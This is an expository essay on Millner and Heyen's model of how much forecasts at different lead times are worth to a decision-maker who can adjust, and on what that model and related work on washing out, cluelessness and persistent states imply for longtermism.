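# Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen on long-run prediction, and what it means for longtermism

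## The question about forecasts and the argument about the far future

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its obvious weak point is that nobody forecasts the distant future well, and much of the criticism focuses on this. In 2021 the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen published a mathematical model of how much a decision-maker gains from forecasts of the near and distant future. They found that good short-run forecasts can be worth much more than good long-run ones to someone who can change course. Their examples include weather, pensions and climate adaptation. Any conclusion about longtermism is an inference from the model and shouldn't be attributed to Millner or Heyen.

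### Long-run uncertainty and long-run forecasts

Millner and Heyen set out to correct an easy mistake, which is to conclude that planners need better long-run forecasts because the long run is very uncertain. The 2018 draft of *Prediction* gives examples of this reasoning: a National Academy of Sciences report promising large social gains from weather forecasts weeks and months ahead, a climate researcher tying successful adaptation to accurate long-run regional projections, and an economist asking for growth forecasts several decades ahead so that states can plan their pensions.

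Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, told a story about this from his time as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather for the following month. The unit's statisticians found these forecasts no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was that the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning purposes.

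Whether someone needs a long-run forecast depends on how easily they can change their decision later. A farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season can't swap it two months later when the rain fails, so the farmer needs a forecast with a long lead time, meaning one made far ahead of the weather it describes. A government that sets payroll taxes to pay for pensions can change the rate as new figures on births and wages come in. To set the rate for 2060, it can use a two-year forecast made in 2058. If changing the tax cost nothing, the government would lose nothing by waiting for that forecast. But changes do have a cost, and a sudden large change usually costs more than a gradual one, so early warning keeps some of its value. Millner and Heyen use their model to work out how much.

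Millner made the point informally in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). Millner said that being bad at long-run forecasting doesn't mean people should work on getting better at it, because "we need to filter those metrics of forecast skill through people's decision processes." Millner advised planners to think about what they are likely to know when later decisions come up, and to remember that they can adjust. The interview applies this to climate adaptation. Climate models predict global change well and local change much less reliably, but a local government that can revise its plans may need only relatively short-run forecasts.

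*Prediction* took about three years to go from conference draft to print. The draft is dated 30 April 2018, when Millner and Heyen were both at the London School of Economics. By the time they issued *Prediction* (2020) as working paper number 7 of that year in the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) series, Millner had moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Heyen to ETH Zurich. The final version, *Prediction* (2021), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. In the introduction to the 2018 draft, Millner and Heyen wrote that short-run predictability "is often more important" than long-run predictability. They later weakened this to the claim that it *can* be more important, which is how they had put it in the abstract all along. A model can show that something is possible across a range of costs and degrees of patience, but not how often real decisions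 fall in that range.

GPI is the paper's only institutional link with longtermism. It was a research institute at Oxford, founded in 2018, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. The ethics of the far future was one of its main subjects. Its series also included papers by outside scholars, and it listed Millner as a research affiliate. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

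### The longtermist argument

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, distinguish two claims. Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today, at least in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. The far future here means the time from about a hundred years from now onward.

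The argument has three steps, and the first is that the expected number of future people is very large. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) start from numbers they regard as cautious. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a 0.1% chance of it gives an expected 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion. That is more than 10,000 times the number alive now. Even a 50% chance that there will be no future people at all would only halve this figure.

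Next comes a moral premise: when something happens does not affect how much it matters. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and two people from torture in a hundred. If the choice has no other effects, they say, one should plainly save the two. (They have no quarrel with preferring a pound now to a pound later, since people expect to be richer later and a pound will then do less for them. Pain isn't like that.)

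Even if the future is vast and its people count equally, that gives nobody a reason to do anything in particular. The longtermist must add a third claim, that some action available now will predictably make that future better, and this claim depends on forecasting. Greaves and colleagues work through an example using an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiply the reduction, one in two million, by 100 trillion expected people and the system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. The result is large because of the 100 trillion, but it also depends on the one in two million, which is a prediction about how a system nobody has built would change a risk. If the system had no effect on the risk, it would save no lives in expectation, however many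 people the future held. If nobody could tell whether it would lower or raise the risk, the size of the future would increase what was at stake without showing whether to build the system.

Greaves and MacAskill's thesis depends on prediction. They evaluate options *ex ante*, by what the information available at the time of decision gives us reason to expect, rather than by how things turn out. So they have to answer the objection that we don't know enough. Greaves and colleagues grant that the long-run value of many actions is hard to predict, but deny that this is true of all actions. Their exceptions involve persistent states, which are conditions that tend to last very long once the world enters them. They picture a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is one such state. Someone who can make it less likely this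 century doesn't need to forecast events over the next million years, but does need to know that their action reduces the risk.

### Washing out and cluelessness

Critics of the third step have two different complaints, and the difference matters for what Millner and Heyen's result can do about either.

An action's expected far-future value washes out when it shrinks because the action's effects become harder to predict with time. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives the example of a charity that hands cash to poor households. One can estimate fairly well how the money affects spending and savings after a year. Estimating its effects after fifty years requires guessing whether it sets off lasting growth in income, how it affects the recipients' children, and how the local economy responds. A sensible person would trust the second estimate less, even if it were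 as large as the first.

How much less is a matter of precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief or a forecast, so that high precision means little uncertainty. Suppose a donor's belief has mean μ and precision λ, and a forecast *s* arrives with precision τ. With normally distributed (bell-curve) beliefs and errors, the donor's new best estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\lambda}\,s + \frac{\lambda}{\tau+\lambda}\,\mu$$

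If a donor's prior has a precision of 1 and a forecast has a precision of 3, the forecast gets a weight of 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 and the prior gets 1/4. If the donor began by expecting no effect and the forecast is for a benefit of 2, the new estimate is 1.5. Precisions add, so the donor now holds this estimate with a precision of 4. A fifty-year forecast of the same benefit might have a precision of only 1/9. With the original prior, its weight would be 1/10 and the estimate would be 0.2. This is a small example of washing out, because the forecast barely changes the donor's estimate. It takes formal models and data to work out how fast precision falls in practice and whether a very long future can make up for it. The decision-maker in Millner and Heyen's model uses the same rule to learn from each new forecast.

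Cluelessness means having no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative. The modern debate about it goes back to the philosopher James Lenman's article "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), which criticised consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Derek Shiller quotes the article's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A hundred years before Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, Angie. He spares her on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

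The genealogy is fanciful, but an act that changes which children people have really does change whom those children meet and have children with, and so on, until after enough generations the population consists of different people, who make a different history. The good that Richard could see in sparing Angie is tiny compared with everything else that followed from it, which nobody in his position could have foreseen. Lenman concluded that we are nearly always in Richard's position, and that a theory which makes everything depend on total consequences therefore can't guide us.

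Shiller doubts that the effects are so large. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffle fairly, you don't change the odds of drawing any card. Similarly, if history contains enough genuine chance, Richard's mercy may have been necessary for Hitler to exist but have hardly changed the probability that the twentieth century would produce someone like him. This reply is attractive, but it works only if chance is part of the basic laws of nature, and Shiller admits that nobody knows whether it is.

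Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), takes another route, but first concedes a lot to Lenman. The effects of small acts don't fade. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child goes on to do is then an effect of stopping. The effects don't cancel out in fact, either. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the typical net result is about 80 units in either direction, and this figure grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves therefore accepts that we can hardly ever do better than even odds at predicting which act will *actually* turn out better.

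But people can't see actual outcomes, so they choose by expected value, and there the unknown effects of helping an old lady cross the road cancel. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If we give the two stories equal probability, they cancel, and only the benefit to her is left to consider. Greaves calls cases of this kind "simple".

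Lenman had objected in advance to this sort of reasoning, because it relies on a principle of indifference, which treats two possibilities as equally likely when the evidence favours neither. The general form of that principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Everyone relies on some restricted version when they treat an unfamiliar coin as equally likely to land heads or tails, and medical statisticians do so when they start from a "flat" prior. Greaves admits she doesn't know how to state the right restriction, and claims only that it clearly allows the principle to be applied to the old lady. That seems fair, but it leaves the boundary of the simple cases to intuition,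 and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the boundary can't be drawn at all.

This does not resolve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, which arises when there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen consequences will tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of small children that the nets prevent. Saving those children also changes the size of the population for generations, directly and through its effect on birth rates, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments rest on different evidence about different things, so no principle of indifference requires treating them as equally strong. The population effects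 may also be larger than the benefit to the children.

The two complaints can therefore lead a donor to different conclusions. If far-future effects wash out, the donor can still estimate them as close to zero, and the near-term benefits settle the choice in favour of the bednets. A donor who is clueless in the complex way has no such estimate to weigh alongside the near-term benefits, so the case for the bednets is as doubtful as the case for the asteroid system, perhaps more so.

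### Forecasting a state and forecasting a difference

How far a result about forecasts applies to this argument also depends on the kind of forecast. A state forecast is about what will happen, while a counterfactual forecast is about what difference an action will make. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied state forecasts over unusually long periods, using judgements that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Researchers can check such forecasts by waiting to see what happens. They can't check in the same way whether a particular treaty would have kept a particular country from getting the bomb, which is a counterfactual question.

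The forecasts in Millner and Heyen's model are state forecasts. The decision-maker tries to match her choice to an outside condition she can't change, as a small firm sets its output to suit a market price. She already knows how well each choice would do under each condition, so she only has to predict the condition. A longtermist funder is trying to change the condition, and needs to know how much a grant will change it. Over short periods, a randomised trial of cash transfers can measure this kind of effect, because the people who didn't get the cash show roughly what would have happened without it. The government setting its payroll tax can count on a better forecast of 2060 as that year approaches, but a funder who waits just as long may still not know how the grant changed the odds of extinction, because there is no control group for the human species.

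## How the model values forecasts at different lead times

Millner and Heyen's decision-maker sets a number, X, each period and tries to keep it close to a moving target, θ. Their worked example is a small firm that can't influence its product's price. Suppose the cost of making one more unit starts at 4 and rises by 2 with each unit of output. If the price is 10, the firm maximizes its profit by making (10 − 4)/2 = 3 units, so θ is 3. Next period's θ depends on next period's price, which the firm doesn't know yet.

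In the model, missing the target costs ½(X − θ)², and changing X costs ½α(change)², where α measures how expensive adjustment is. A firm can handle a small change with overtime or a slightly larger order from a supplier. For a big change, it has to hire people, buy machines and negotiate new contracts, which is cheaper with time to prepare. The decision-maker wants to minimize the total of both costs over an infinite future, giving each period β times the weight of the one before. The discount factor β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.95, a cost ten periods away counts about 60% as much as the same cost now. A period is the time between forecast updates, such as a day for weather or a quarter for inflation.

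In *Valuing predictability*, Millner and Heyen (2017) describe Anna, who runs a disaster-relief agency on the US East Coast. On Sunday she learns that a hurricane will probably make landfall on Friday, though nobody knows where. She makes a first plan, knowing that the forecast will improve each day and that each change of plan will be costly. Sunday's forecast is worth less to someone who will get a good one on Thursday, so Millner and Heyen value the forecasting service as a whole. In their model, the decision-maker receives a new forecast of every future target at the end of each period. The forecast one step ahead has precision τ<sub>1</sub>, the forecast two steps ahead has precision τ<sub>2</sub>, and so on. She combines each forecast with her existing beliefs using the weighting rule from the donor example, so the precisions add.

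Before Millner and Heyen, economists valued forecasts mostly for people who choose only once. David Blackwell (1953) worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision-maker. Others valued weather forecasts for someone making a single choice between two options. Arrow and Fisher (1974) let the decision-maker learn something before a second choice, but a model with a last period is biased towards short-run forecasts because it contains more of them. Over ten periods, for example, there are ten one-step forecasts and only one ten-step forecast. Millner and Heyen avoid this bias by using a model with no last period.

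Millner and Heyen also make the targets independent of one another, whereas in older versions of this adjustment model each period's target depends on the last. If, for example, a high price this year makes a high price next year more likely, a forecast of this year's price also helps predict next year's, so nobody can say what accuracy at one particular lead time is worth.

### Why early warning helps

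With α = 3, moving X by 10 units in one step costs ½ × 3 × 10² = 150. Ten steps of one unit cost 1.5 each, or 15 in all. A decision-maker who knows about a change well in advance can therefore greatly reduce this cost by moving gradually, so the formula favours long-run forecasts. Millner and Heyen therefore regard it as a cautious assumption. If cost rose in proportion to the change, ten small steps would cost as much as one big one, and nobody would have a reason to move early. Costello and colleagues (2001) found something similar in a linear model of a renewable resource, where forecasts more than one step ahead had no value to the manager.

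Gradual change has a price too, because moving towards tomorrow's target usually means moving away from today's. The best compromise is a weighted average:

$$X_{\text{new}} = a\,X_{\text{old}} + b_0\mu_0 + b_1\mu_1 + b_2\mu_2 + \dots$$

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the target she expects *t* periods from now, and

$$a=\frac{c-\sqrt{c^2-4\alpha^2\beta}}{2\alpha\beta}\quad\text{with } c=1+\alpha+\alpha\beta,\qquad b_t=\frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t$$

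The weights sum to 1. If adjustment is free, *a* is 0 and she goes straight to the target she expects now. As α grows, *a* approaches 1 and she stays where she is. For α = 3 and β = 0.95, *a* is about 0.58, so she keeps more than half of the inherited choice. The weights on expected targets start at about 0.19 and fall by a factor of about 0.55 each period, to 0.11, then 0.06. Because *a* is below 1, the influence of any one choice on later ones fades, which matters for washing out.

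These weights fall quickly as lead time grows. Suppose she has inherited X = 0, the target is also 0, and she expects the target to jump to 10 and stay there. If the jump comes this period, she moves to about 4.2. If it is one period away, she moves to 2.3, if three periods away, to 0.7, and if ten periods away, by only about 0.01. Even with early warning, she barely adjusts until the jump is near. This example uses α = 3, which is already a high adjustment cost. Millner and Heyen calculate that at this level her choices follow less than 10% of the variability in the target.

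The rule uses only her best guesses about the targets. She acts in the same way on an expected target of 5 whether she is nearly sure of it or nearly ignorant, which economists call certainty equivalence. Uncertainty still costs her, since poor guesses take X to the wrong place. Millner and Heyen derive this cost exactly:

$$\text{cost of uncertainty} = \tfrac12\, b_0\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\beta^{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(a^2\beta^2)^k\,\frac{1}{\lambda_{n+k}+\tau_{k+1}+\dots+\tau_{k+n}}$$

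The fraction is the variance of the belief she will hold *n* periods from now about the target *k* periods after that. Its denominator is the sum of the precision of her original belief, λ<sub>n+k</sub>, and the precisions of all the forecasts of that target she will have received by then. The factor a²β² is about 0.30 in the running example, so when she makes a choice, uncertainty about the next target matters 30% as much as uncertainty about the current one, and uncertainty about the target after that matters 9% as much. A forecast is valuable because it reduces the loss from this uncertainty.

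### A first measure, which favours the long run

The easiest way to compare lead times is to suppose that all forecasts are very weak, so that none of them makes another redundant. Millner and Heyen then compare a small amount of extra precision *m* steps ahead with the same amount one step ahead:

$$R_m=\beta^{m-1}\times\phi^{-(m-1)}\times\left[1+a^2\beta+(a^2\beta)^2+\dots+(a^2\beta)^{m-1}\right]$$

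The three factors stand, in order, for discounting, uncertainty and early warning. Discounting counts against longer forecasts, because they are about more distant costs.

Uncertainty adds to the value of long-run forecasts, because a small gain in precision reduces the variance of a vague belief more than that of a sharp one. An extra 0.1 of precision reduces a variance of 1 to 0.91, but a variance of 4 to 2.86. The parameter φ sets how fast the decision-maker's original beliefs get vaguer as they look further ahead. At φ = 1 the beliefs are equally precise at every distance, and at φ = 0.9 the square of their precision falls by 10% per period.

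The early-warning factor also rises with lead time, because a ten-step forecast improves all ten decisions made before its target arrives. For α = 3 and β = 0.95 the numbers are:

| Lead time (steps) | Discounting | Uncertainty, φ = 0.9 | Early warning | R<sub>m</sub>, φ = 0.9 | R<sub>m</sub>, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
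| 10 | 0.63 | 2.58 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 7.40 | 1.46 | 4.08 | 0.55 |

When φ is 0.9, a ten-step forecast looks worth more than twice as much as a one-step forecast, and R<sub>m</sub> keeps rising indefinitely, as it does whenever φ is below β. When φ is above β, R<sub>m</sub> either falls from the start or rises to a single peak and then falls. With φ = 1 and β = 0.95, R<sub>m</sub> peaks beyond one step only if α is above about 0.4, and at α = 3 it peaks at three steps.

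The figure of 2.38 is right for a single forecast that arrives today and is never updated. The 2018 draft applies the same formula to forecasts that arrive every period, which can't be correct when φ is below β. Someone with no adjustment costs only needs to know each target when it arrives, so a stream of one-step forecasts gives her everything that an equally precise stream of ten-step forecasts would, and also covers the first nine targets. Yet the formula makes the ten-step stream worth 1.6 times as much. The error arises because the sums being compared become infinite in the limit that Millner and Heyen take. Taking the limit after forming the ratio cancels the discounting and uncertainty factors and leaves only the effect of early warning. In the running example, the ten-step stream is then worth about 1.5 times the one-step stream instead of 2.4 times. The error overstates the value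 of long-run forecasts, so correcting it doesn't weaken the paper's conclusion.

Millner and Heyen offer the measure only as a naive baseline and say it resembles the mistake they set out to correct.

### How repeated updating reverses the result

In the running example, the early-warning factor of 1.46 is the sum of 1 for the last decision before the target arrives, 0.32 for the decision before that, 0.10 for the one before that, and very little for earlier decisions. About 68% of the ten-step forecast's value therefore comes from the last decision, and 97% from the last three. By then the decision-maker can also use the one-, two- and three-step forecasts of the same target, if they are accurate enough to help.

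Suppose the decision-maker's original belief has a precision of 1 and she gets a ten-step forecast that also has a precision of 1. With no other forecast, it halves the variance at her last decision, from 1 to 0.5. If she also gets a one-step forecast with a precision of 9, that variance is 0.1 without the ten-step forecast and 0.091 with it, so the same ten-step forecast now reduces the variance by only 0.009. Forecasts at different lead times are substitutes in the sense that the better one is, the less an improvement in another is worth. The substitution is lopsided because a short-run forecast helps with the target that is about to arrive and can also correct the errors of a long-run forecast later.

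To measure the whole effect, Millner and Heyen give the decision-maker an imaginary "predictability budget", a fixed total of precision to divide among lead times. They prove that there is only one best division, but no formula gives it, so they compute it numerically. In the main calculation, β is 0.95 and the total budget equals the precision of her original belief about the current target. She puts most of the budget into forecasts one to four steps ahead, even at φ = 0.9, where the most distant forecasts available scored highest on the first measure. With a higher adjustment cost, she moves some of the budget to longer lead times, but even at α = 8 she puts very little of it beyond ten steps.

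The size of the budget matters more than anything else Millner and Heyen vary. When they make it fifty times larger, forecasts outweigh the original beliefs so heavily that how fast those beliefs get vaguer with distance makes no difference. When they make it fifty times smaller, forecasts are too weak to replace one another, and the results resemble those of the first measure. At φ = 1 she puts the whole budget on the single most valuable lead time, and at φ = 0.9 she spreads it over noticeably longer lead times than in the main calculation.

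Millner and Heyen dismiss the small budget as unrealistic. In practice, they say, forecasts are about as precise as the beliefs people already hold, often because those beliefs came from forecasts. That is plausible for weather and climate, but less obviously true of subjects where forecasters have little to add to what people already believe. For those subjects, the small-budget calculation may be the relevant one. So the model shows that short-run predictability *can be* much more important than long-run predictability, even when adjustment is expensive and the long run very uncertain, provided that the short-run forecasts are good enough to act on.

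The budget treats a unit of precision as equally easy to gain at every lead time, which is surely false. Millner and Heyen stress that the budget is a device for comparing the benefits of better forecasts, not their costs. In the 2017 version they argue that including costs would strengthen their case. Meteorologists can often improve a short-run forecast by measuring current conditions better, for instance with more weather stations. Errors in long-run forecasts tend to come from gaps in the theory, which can be filled only by a scientific breakthrough that may never happen.

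### Hurricane tracks

Millner and Heyen also applied the model to real forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks. Between 1970 and 2015, the errors in these forecasts shrank at every lead time, and most at the long ones. The American Economic Association reported in 2021 that forecasts 72 hours ahead had become more accurate than forecasts 24 hours ahead were forty years earlier. Millner and Heyen converted the errors into precisions and calculated how much of the total gain in value came from each lead time between 12 and 120 hours. To do this, they adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among those who produced it.

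For a moderately flexible user, with α no higher than 1, much of the gain came from fairly small improvements in the shortest-range forecasts. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed significantly only for users with a high α, above about 4. Even for them, the large improvements beyond 96 hours made up less than 15% of the gain. Millner and Heyen asked how much forecasts two to four weeks ahead could add if much better five-day forecasts had added so little.

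The example illustrates the model well, but it is a weak basis for setting a weather forecasting budget. Millner and Heyen tried out values of α instead of measuring it for a real relief agency. The independence assumption also fits hurricanes poorly, because a storm's position on Thursday strongly predicts its position on Friday.

### Where the model stops

The model uses a squared loss, so a miss of a given size is equally bad wherever the target is. In practice, the harm usually depends on the target. Sending supplies to the wrong stretch of empty coast, for example, matters less than sending them to the wrong city. Millner and Heyen accept that information about some states of the world is worth more than information about others, and describe their results as a symmetric baseline. They could not have solved the model without the squared loss.

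The decision-maker also has to discount the future. At β = 0.95, a cost a hundred periods away counts for about 0.6% of the same cost now. How steep this is in calendar time depends on the length of a period, and in the hurricane calculation the discount is only 5% a year. Millner and Heyen's calculations include quite patient decision-makers, but none who give every period equal weight, as the longtermist argument does.

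A very high α doesn't represent an irreversible choice. As α grows without limit, the decision-maker keeps whatever X she inherited, so forecasts are useless to her at every lead time. The farmer, by contrast, can still choose which crop to plant, but can't change it later. Adjustment costs with a large fixed part raise a similar problem, because they lead people to adjust rarely and in big jumps. Millner and Heyen couldn't solve the model with such costs. They expect discounting to decide which lead times matter most in it, but this is a guess, and someone who will be stuck with a choice for years would obviously want to know what those years will bring. Extinction is even further from what the model describes, because nobody is left to adjust anything afterwards.

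The decision-maker can't influence the target, so Millner and Heyen think the model is a fair abstract picture of local adaptation to climate change, but not of global mitigation. A town planning its sea defences can take the future climate as given, but decisions about global mitigation change emissions, which help to determine the climate being predicted.

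## Washing out: how fast expected far-future value shrinks

A donor who pays for bednets today can't later change what that money did, the way a town can revise its sea defences as climate forecasts improve, so the donor has to judge the far-future effects using today's forecasts. How much those effects should count depends on how quickly forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

### A discount that comes from ignorance

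In 2021 Duncan Webb turned this into a model. A donor forecasts an action's benefit in each future year. The donor cares about all years equally, but the forecasts are noisier for later years. The forecasting error function, f(t), gives the variance of the noise in the forecast for year *t*. Before doing any research, the donor expects the action to make no difference, so the prior belief has a mean of zero, and its variance is σ².

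The forecast for year *t* has a precision of 1/f(t) and the prior a precision of 1/σ², so by the earlier weighting rule the forecast gets the weight

$$w(t)=\frac{1/f(t)}{1/f(t)+1/\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{1+f(t)/\sigma^2}$$

At a weight of a tenth, for example, the donor treats a forecast benefit of 100 as a benefit of 10.

Suppose the forecast benefit is the same every year for ever, and the noise grows as f(t) = kt<sup>q</sup>. In the distant future, the weight is then roughly proportional to 1/t<sup>q</sup>. If the noise grows linearly (q = 1), the yearly values shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum has no upper limit. If q = 2, they shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum stays below a fixed number. An endless benefit therefore has a bounded expected value only if the noise grows faster than linearly.

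This result depends heavily on two assumptions about the prior. The first is that its mean is zero, which makes the donor's estimate shrink towards zero. Someone choosing from a list that a careful colleague has already filtered should start with a positive mean, and the estimate would then shrink towards that. The second is that σ² is the same for every year, whereas Millner and Heyen let the decision-maker's original beliefs get vaguer with distance. If σ² grew as fast as f(t), the weight would never fall. One could also argue that σ² should shrink over time, which would make washing out faster, because an action today can probably change the world less in ten million years than in ten.

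### Eight trials and a long extrapolation

For Rethink Priorities, David Bernard put numbers into Webb's model using eight randomised trials in development economics. Four tested cash grants or transfers, in Colombia, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Uganda. The other four tested deworming in Kenya, grants and an HIV course in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, and a programme to lift very poor households out of poverty in India.

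Bernard took the forecasts from joint work with Jojo Lee and Victor Wang. They had fitted a statistical model to other data to learn how short-run outcomes are related to long-run ones. They then used each trial's early results to predict later results separately for the treatment and control groups, and took the difference. These counterfactual forecasts are closer to what a longtermist needs than forecasts of wars or borders. On average, the forecasts were too pessimistic about the treatments, and Bernard corrected for this before measuring the noise.

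Some outcomes are harder to forecast than others, so Bernard compared forecasts of the same outcome from different distances. For example, one can predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years using two years of data or six. For each extra year of distance, the variance of the forecast error rose by 0.0009 times the variance of the outcome in the control group. The standard error was 0.0011, so the data can't rule out that the error variance stays constant and there is no washing out.

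For σ² Bernard used 0.054, the variance of the trials' actual long-run effects. If the noise keeps growing in a straight line, a forecast then loses half its weight after about 62 years. Bernard's estimates for other assumptions vary enormously:

| Assumption about the growth of noise | Years until weight is 10% | Years until weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (0.0009 a year) | 561 | 6,168 |
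| Upper end of its 95% interval | 158 | 1,735 |
| No correction for hard and easy outcomes (0.0026 a year) | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper end of that interval | 84 | 923 |
| Faster than linear (q = 3/2) | 68 | 337 |
| Slower than linear (q = 2/3) | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The data cover at most 20 years, and only the deworming trial ran for more than 12. Under the main estimate, a forecast still has about three quarters of its full weight at 20 years, so the rest of the fall is extrapolated. Bernard calls the straight-line assumption "heroic". The trials may also make long-run forecasting look better than it is, since researchers are more likely to follow up a programme for many years if they expect its effects to last.

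Bernard assumed the values of *q* in the last two rows because the data were too sparse to estimate them. The range is also wide partly because the straight and curved lines are set to give the same noise after one year, so they are already well apart by year 20, where the data end. If they agreed at year 20 instead, the range for 10% would run from about 185 to about 3,000 years, which is narrower than 68 to 13,276 but still too wide to settle much.

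Webb's example shows how such rates can reverse a choice. A bednet programme is predicted to produce 100 units of benefit a year for 70 years. A second programme is predicted to produce nothing for 200 years and then 50 units a year until year 1000. At face value, the bednets are worth 7,000 units and the second programme 40,000, or 5.7 times as much. At Bernard's rate, f(t)/σ² grows by 0.0009/0.054, or one sixtieth, each year. The bednets are then worth about 4,640 units and the second programme about 4,220, or 0.9 times as much.

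This is only an illustration, because Bernard's rate comes from outcomes such as income and height over a few years, and nobody knows whether it fits healthy life in the year 3000. But it does show how little a longer future helps when noise grows linearly. If the second programme's benefits continued until year one million, they would be worth about 7,100 times as much as the bednets before weighting, but only 5.3 times as much after weighting. The weighted total can grow without limit, but each tenfold increase in duration adds only about 6,900 units.

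### States that last

Longtermists reply by pointing to persistent states. Once the golf ball on the windy green has dropped into a hole, its position in an hour is as easy to predict as its position in a minute. If preventing extinction is like getting the ball into a hole, a model in which noise grows steadily does not describe its effects correctly.

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. A public-health programme yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a QALY is one year of life in full health). Pandemic research raises the probability that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate this increase, *p*, cautiously, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if it did nothing else for a thousand years. The $1 million pays for a tiny share of that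 effort, so *p* is one in 50 trillion.

Later events can still cancel the gain, and Tarsney calls them nullifying events. Another catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity does die out, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If nullifying events happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability that none has happened by year *t* is e<sup>−rt</sup>. The research is then worth

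$$p\,v\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt\;\approx\;\frac{p\,v}{r}$$

where *v* is the value of civilisation per year and *T* is the time at which Earth becomes uninhabitable, about 500 million years from now. The approximation holds as long as a nullifying event is likely before *T*.

Tarsney sets *v* at 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly today's level, so *pv* is 0.00012. The research then beats the health programme's 10,000 QALYs only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or one nullifying event in 83 million years. This condition is hard to meet, since new intelligent species might well evolve on Earth more often than that. It is much easier to meet if humanity settles other stars, because the number of stars within reach grows with roughly the cube of time. If ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and 300 million people live at each star, *r* only has to be below 0.000135, or one event in about 7,400 years.

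Persistence can make the discount much gentler for a long time, but it doesn't remove it. At a rate of 0.000135, the weight on the future takes about 17,000 years to fall to 10%, compared with 561 years in Bernard's main estimate. After about 50,000 years the order reverses, because exponential decay is eventually faster than the decay in Webb's linear case.

Tarsney chose pessimistic figures for most of the inputs. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and the future Earth held a hundred times as much value as today's, *r* would only have to be below 0.006 a year, even if civilisation stayed on Earth. But nobody has data on *r*. It depends partly on how often civilisations arise elsewhere in the universe, and Tarsney notes that plausible estimates of this span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

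Uncertainty about *r* helps the longtermist. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. After a thousand years, the first rate leaves almost nothing and the second leaves 90%, so the expected weight is 45%. Using the average rate, about 0.5%, would give less than 1%. Almost all of the expected weight comes from the low rate, so Tarsney asks how much probability a sensible person must give to favourable assumptions. With a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is then at most one in a million, the research is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme.

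Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, and even then the grant has only a one-in-50-trillion chance of making the difference. Many people think expected-value reasoning goes wrong when its conclusions depend on such tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Tarsney shares some of this unease and leaves the matter open. Someone who thinks that space settlement is likely and that $1 million can do far more to reduce the risk doesn't have to rely on such small probabilities, so part of the disagreement is about facts.

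Tarsney also raises the worry that a civilisation might last without staying good. If its institutions and values drifted between good and terrible, saving it could have an expected value close to zero. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. But even a rough balance would greatly reduce the value, and the model's thresholds assume a constant benefit for each person who lives.

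In a Rethink Priorities study, Bernard defends using Webb's model even for extinction, because the difference between a world with the grant and one without it is still a stream of value over time. That is true, but forecasting error rates for cash grants and deworming are weak evidence about that stream. Tarsney's model describes extinction better, but Webb's has an input that researchers can measure.

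### How many decisions are like this?

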